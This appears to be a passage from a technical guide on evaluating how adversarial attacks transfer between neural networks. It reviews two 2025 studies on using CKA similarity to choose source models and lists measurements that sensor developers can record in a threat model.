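A manufacturer has full access to its own model, so it can compare it with likely source models before selling the product. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested whether such comparisons predict transfer between 20 image networks under 14 attacks. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks' layers respond to the same inputs. No attack showed a consistent correlation between CKA and transfer across all the networks.

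A decision tree that also used the number of layers in each network predicted success well for black-box and Carlini-Wagner attacks. However, average success for these attacks was always between 92% and 94%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so guessing 93% every time would also have looked accurate. These averages are higher than the 87% average for attacks on the source networks, although direct attacks should normally do better. The scores may therefore include images that the targets already mislabelled.

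The study's comparison of individual networks agrees better with Demontis and colleagues. Small, simple networks tended to be the best sources, and the largest network was the most vulnerable target for all 14 attacks.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using CKA to choose test models instead of relying on one similar source. Since nobody can test every source, they recommend more than two, and preferably five or more, including some very similar to the target and some very different from it. They suggest CKA scores of at least 0.55 for the similar models and at most 0.35 for the different ones. They also propose using regression to estimate the risk, but present no new experiments. The thresholds come from image networks, whose scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, so sensor developers would have to find their own.

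Choosing dissimilar source models is sensible even if CKA predicts transfer poorly, because the evaluator may guess wrong about which source is most dangerous. For an ankle tracker, the evaluator might use a simple model trained on ankle data, an early-stage copy of the product's network, and a model trained on wrist data.

### What to record besides "same" or "different" data

A threat model should specify which parts of the knowledge tuple the attacker shares with the target and how the attacker may build and choose source models. The evaluator can then add measurements that help explain the result.

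| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Source models' designs, regularization and length of training | Sources trained on the same data can differ greatly in strength |
| Number of sources, and how the attacker chooses between them | A diverse set may do better than the closest match |
| Direction of transfer | Swapping source and target can change the result |
| Gradient alignment on the attacked windows | It compares the models' responses to small changes, which clean accuracy doesn't |
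| Size of the target's gradients, compared with models of the same kind | A sensitive target may fail even against a poorly aligned source |
| Target's labels for clean windows and for equally large random noise | They can reveal a default class |

The first two rows describe the attacker, so the evaluator should set them before the test. If the threat model lets the attacker choose any source but the experiment uses only one, a low success rate may just mean that the experimenters chose a poor source.
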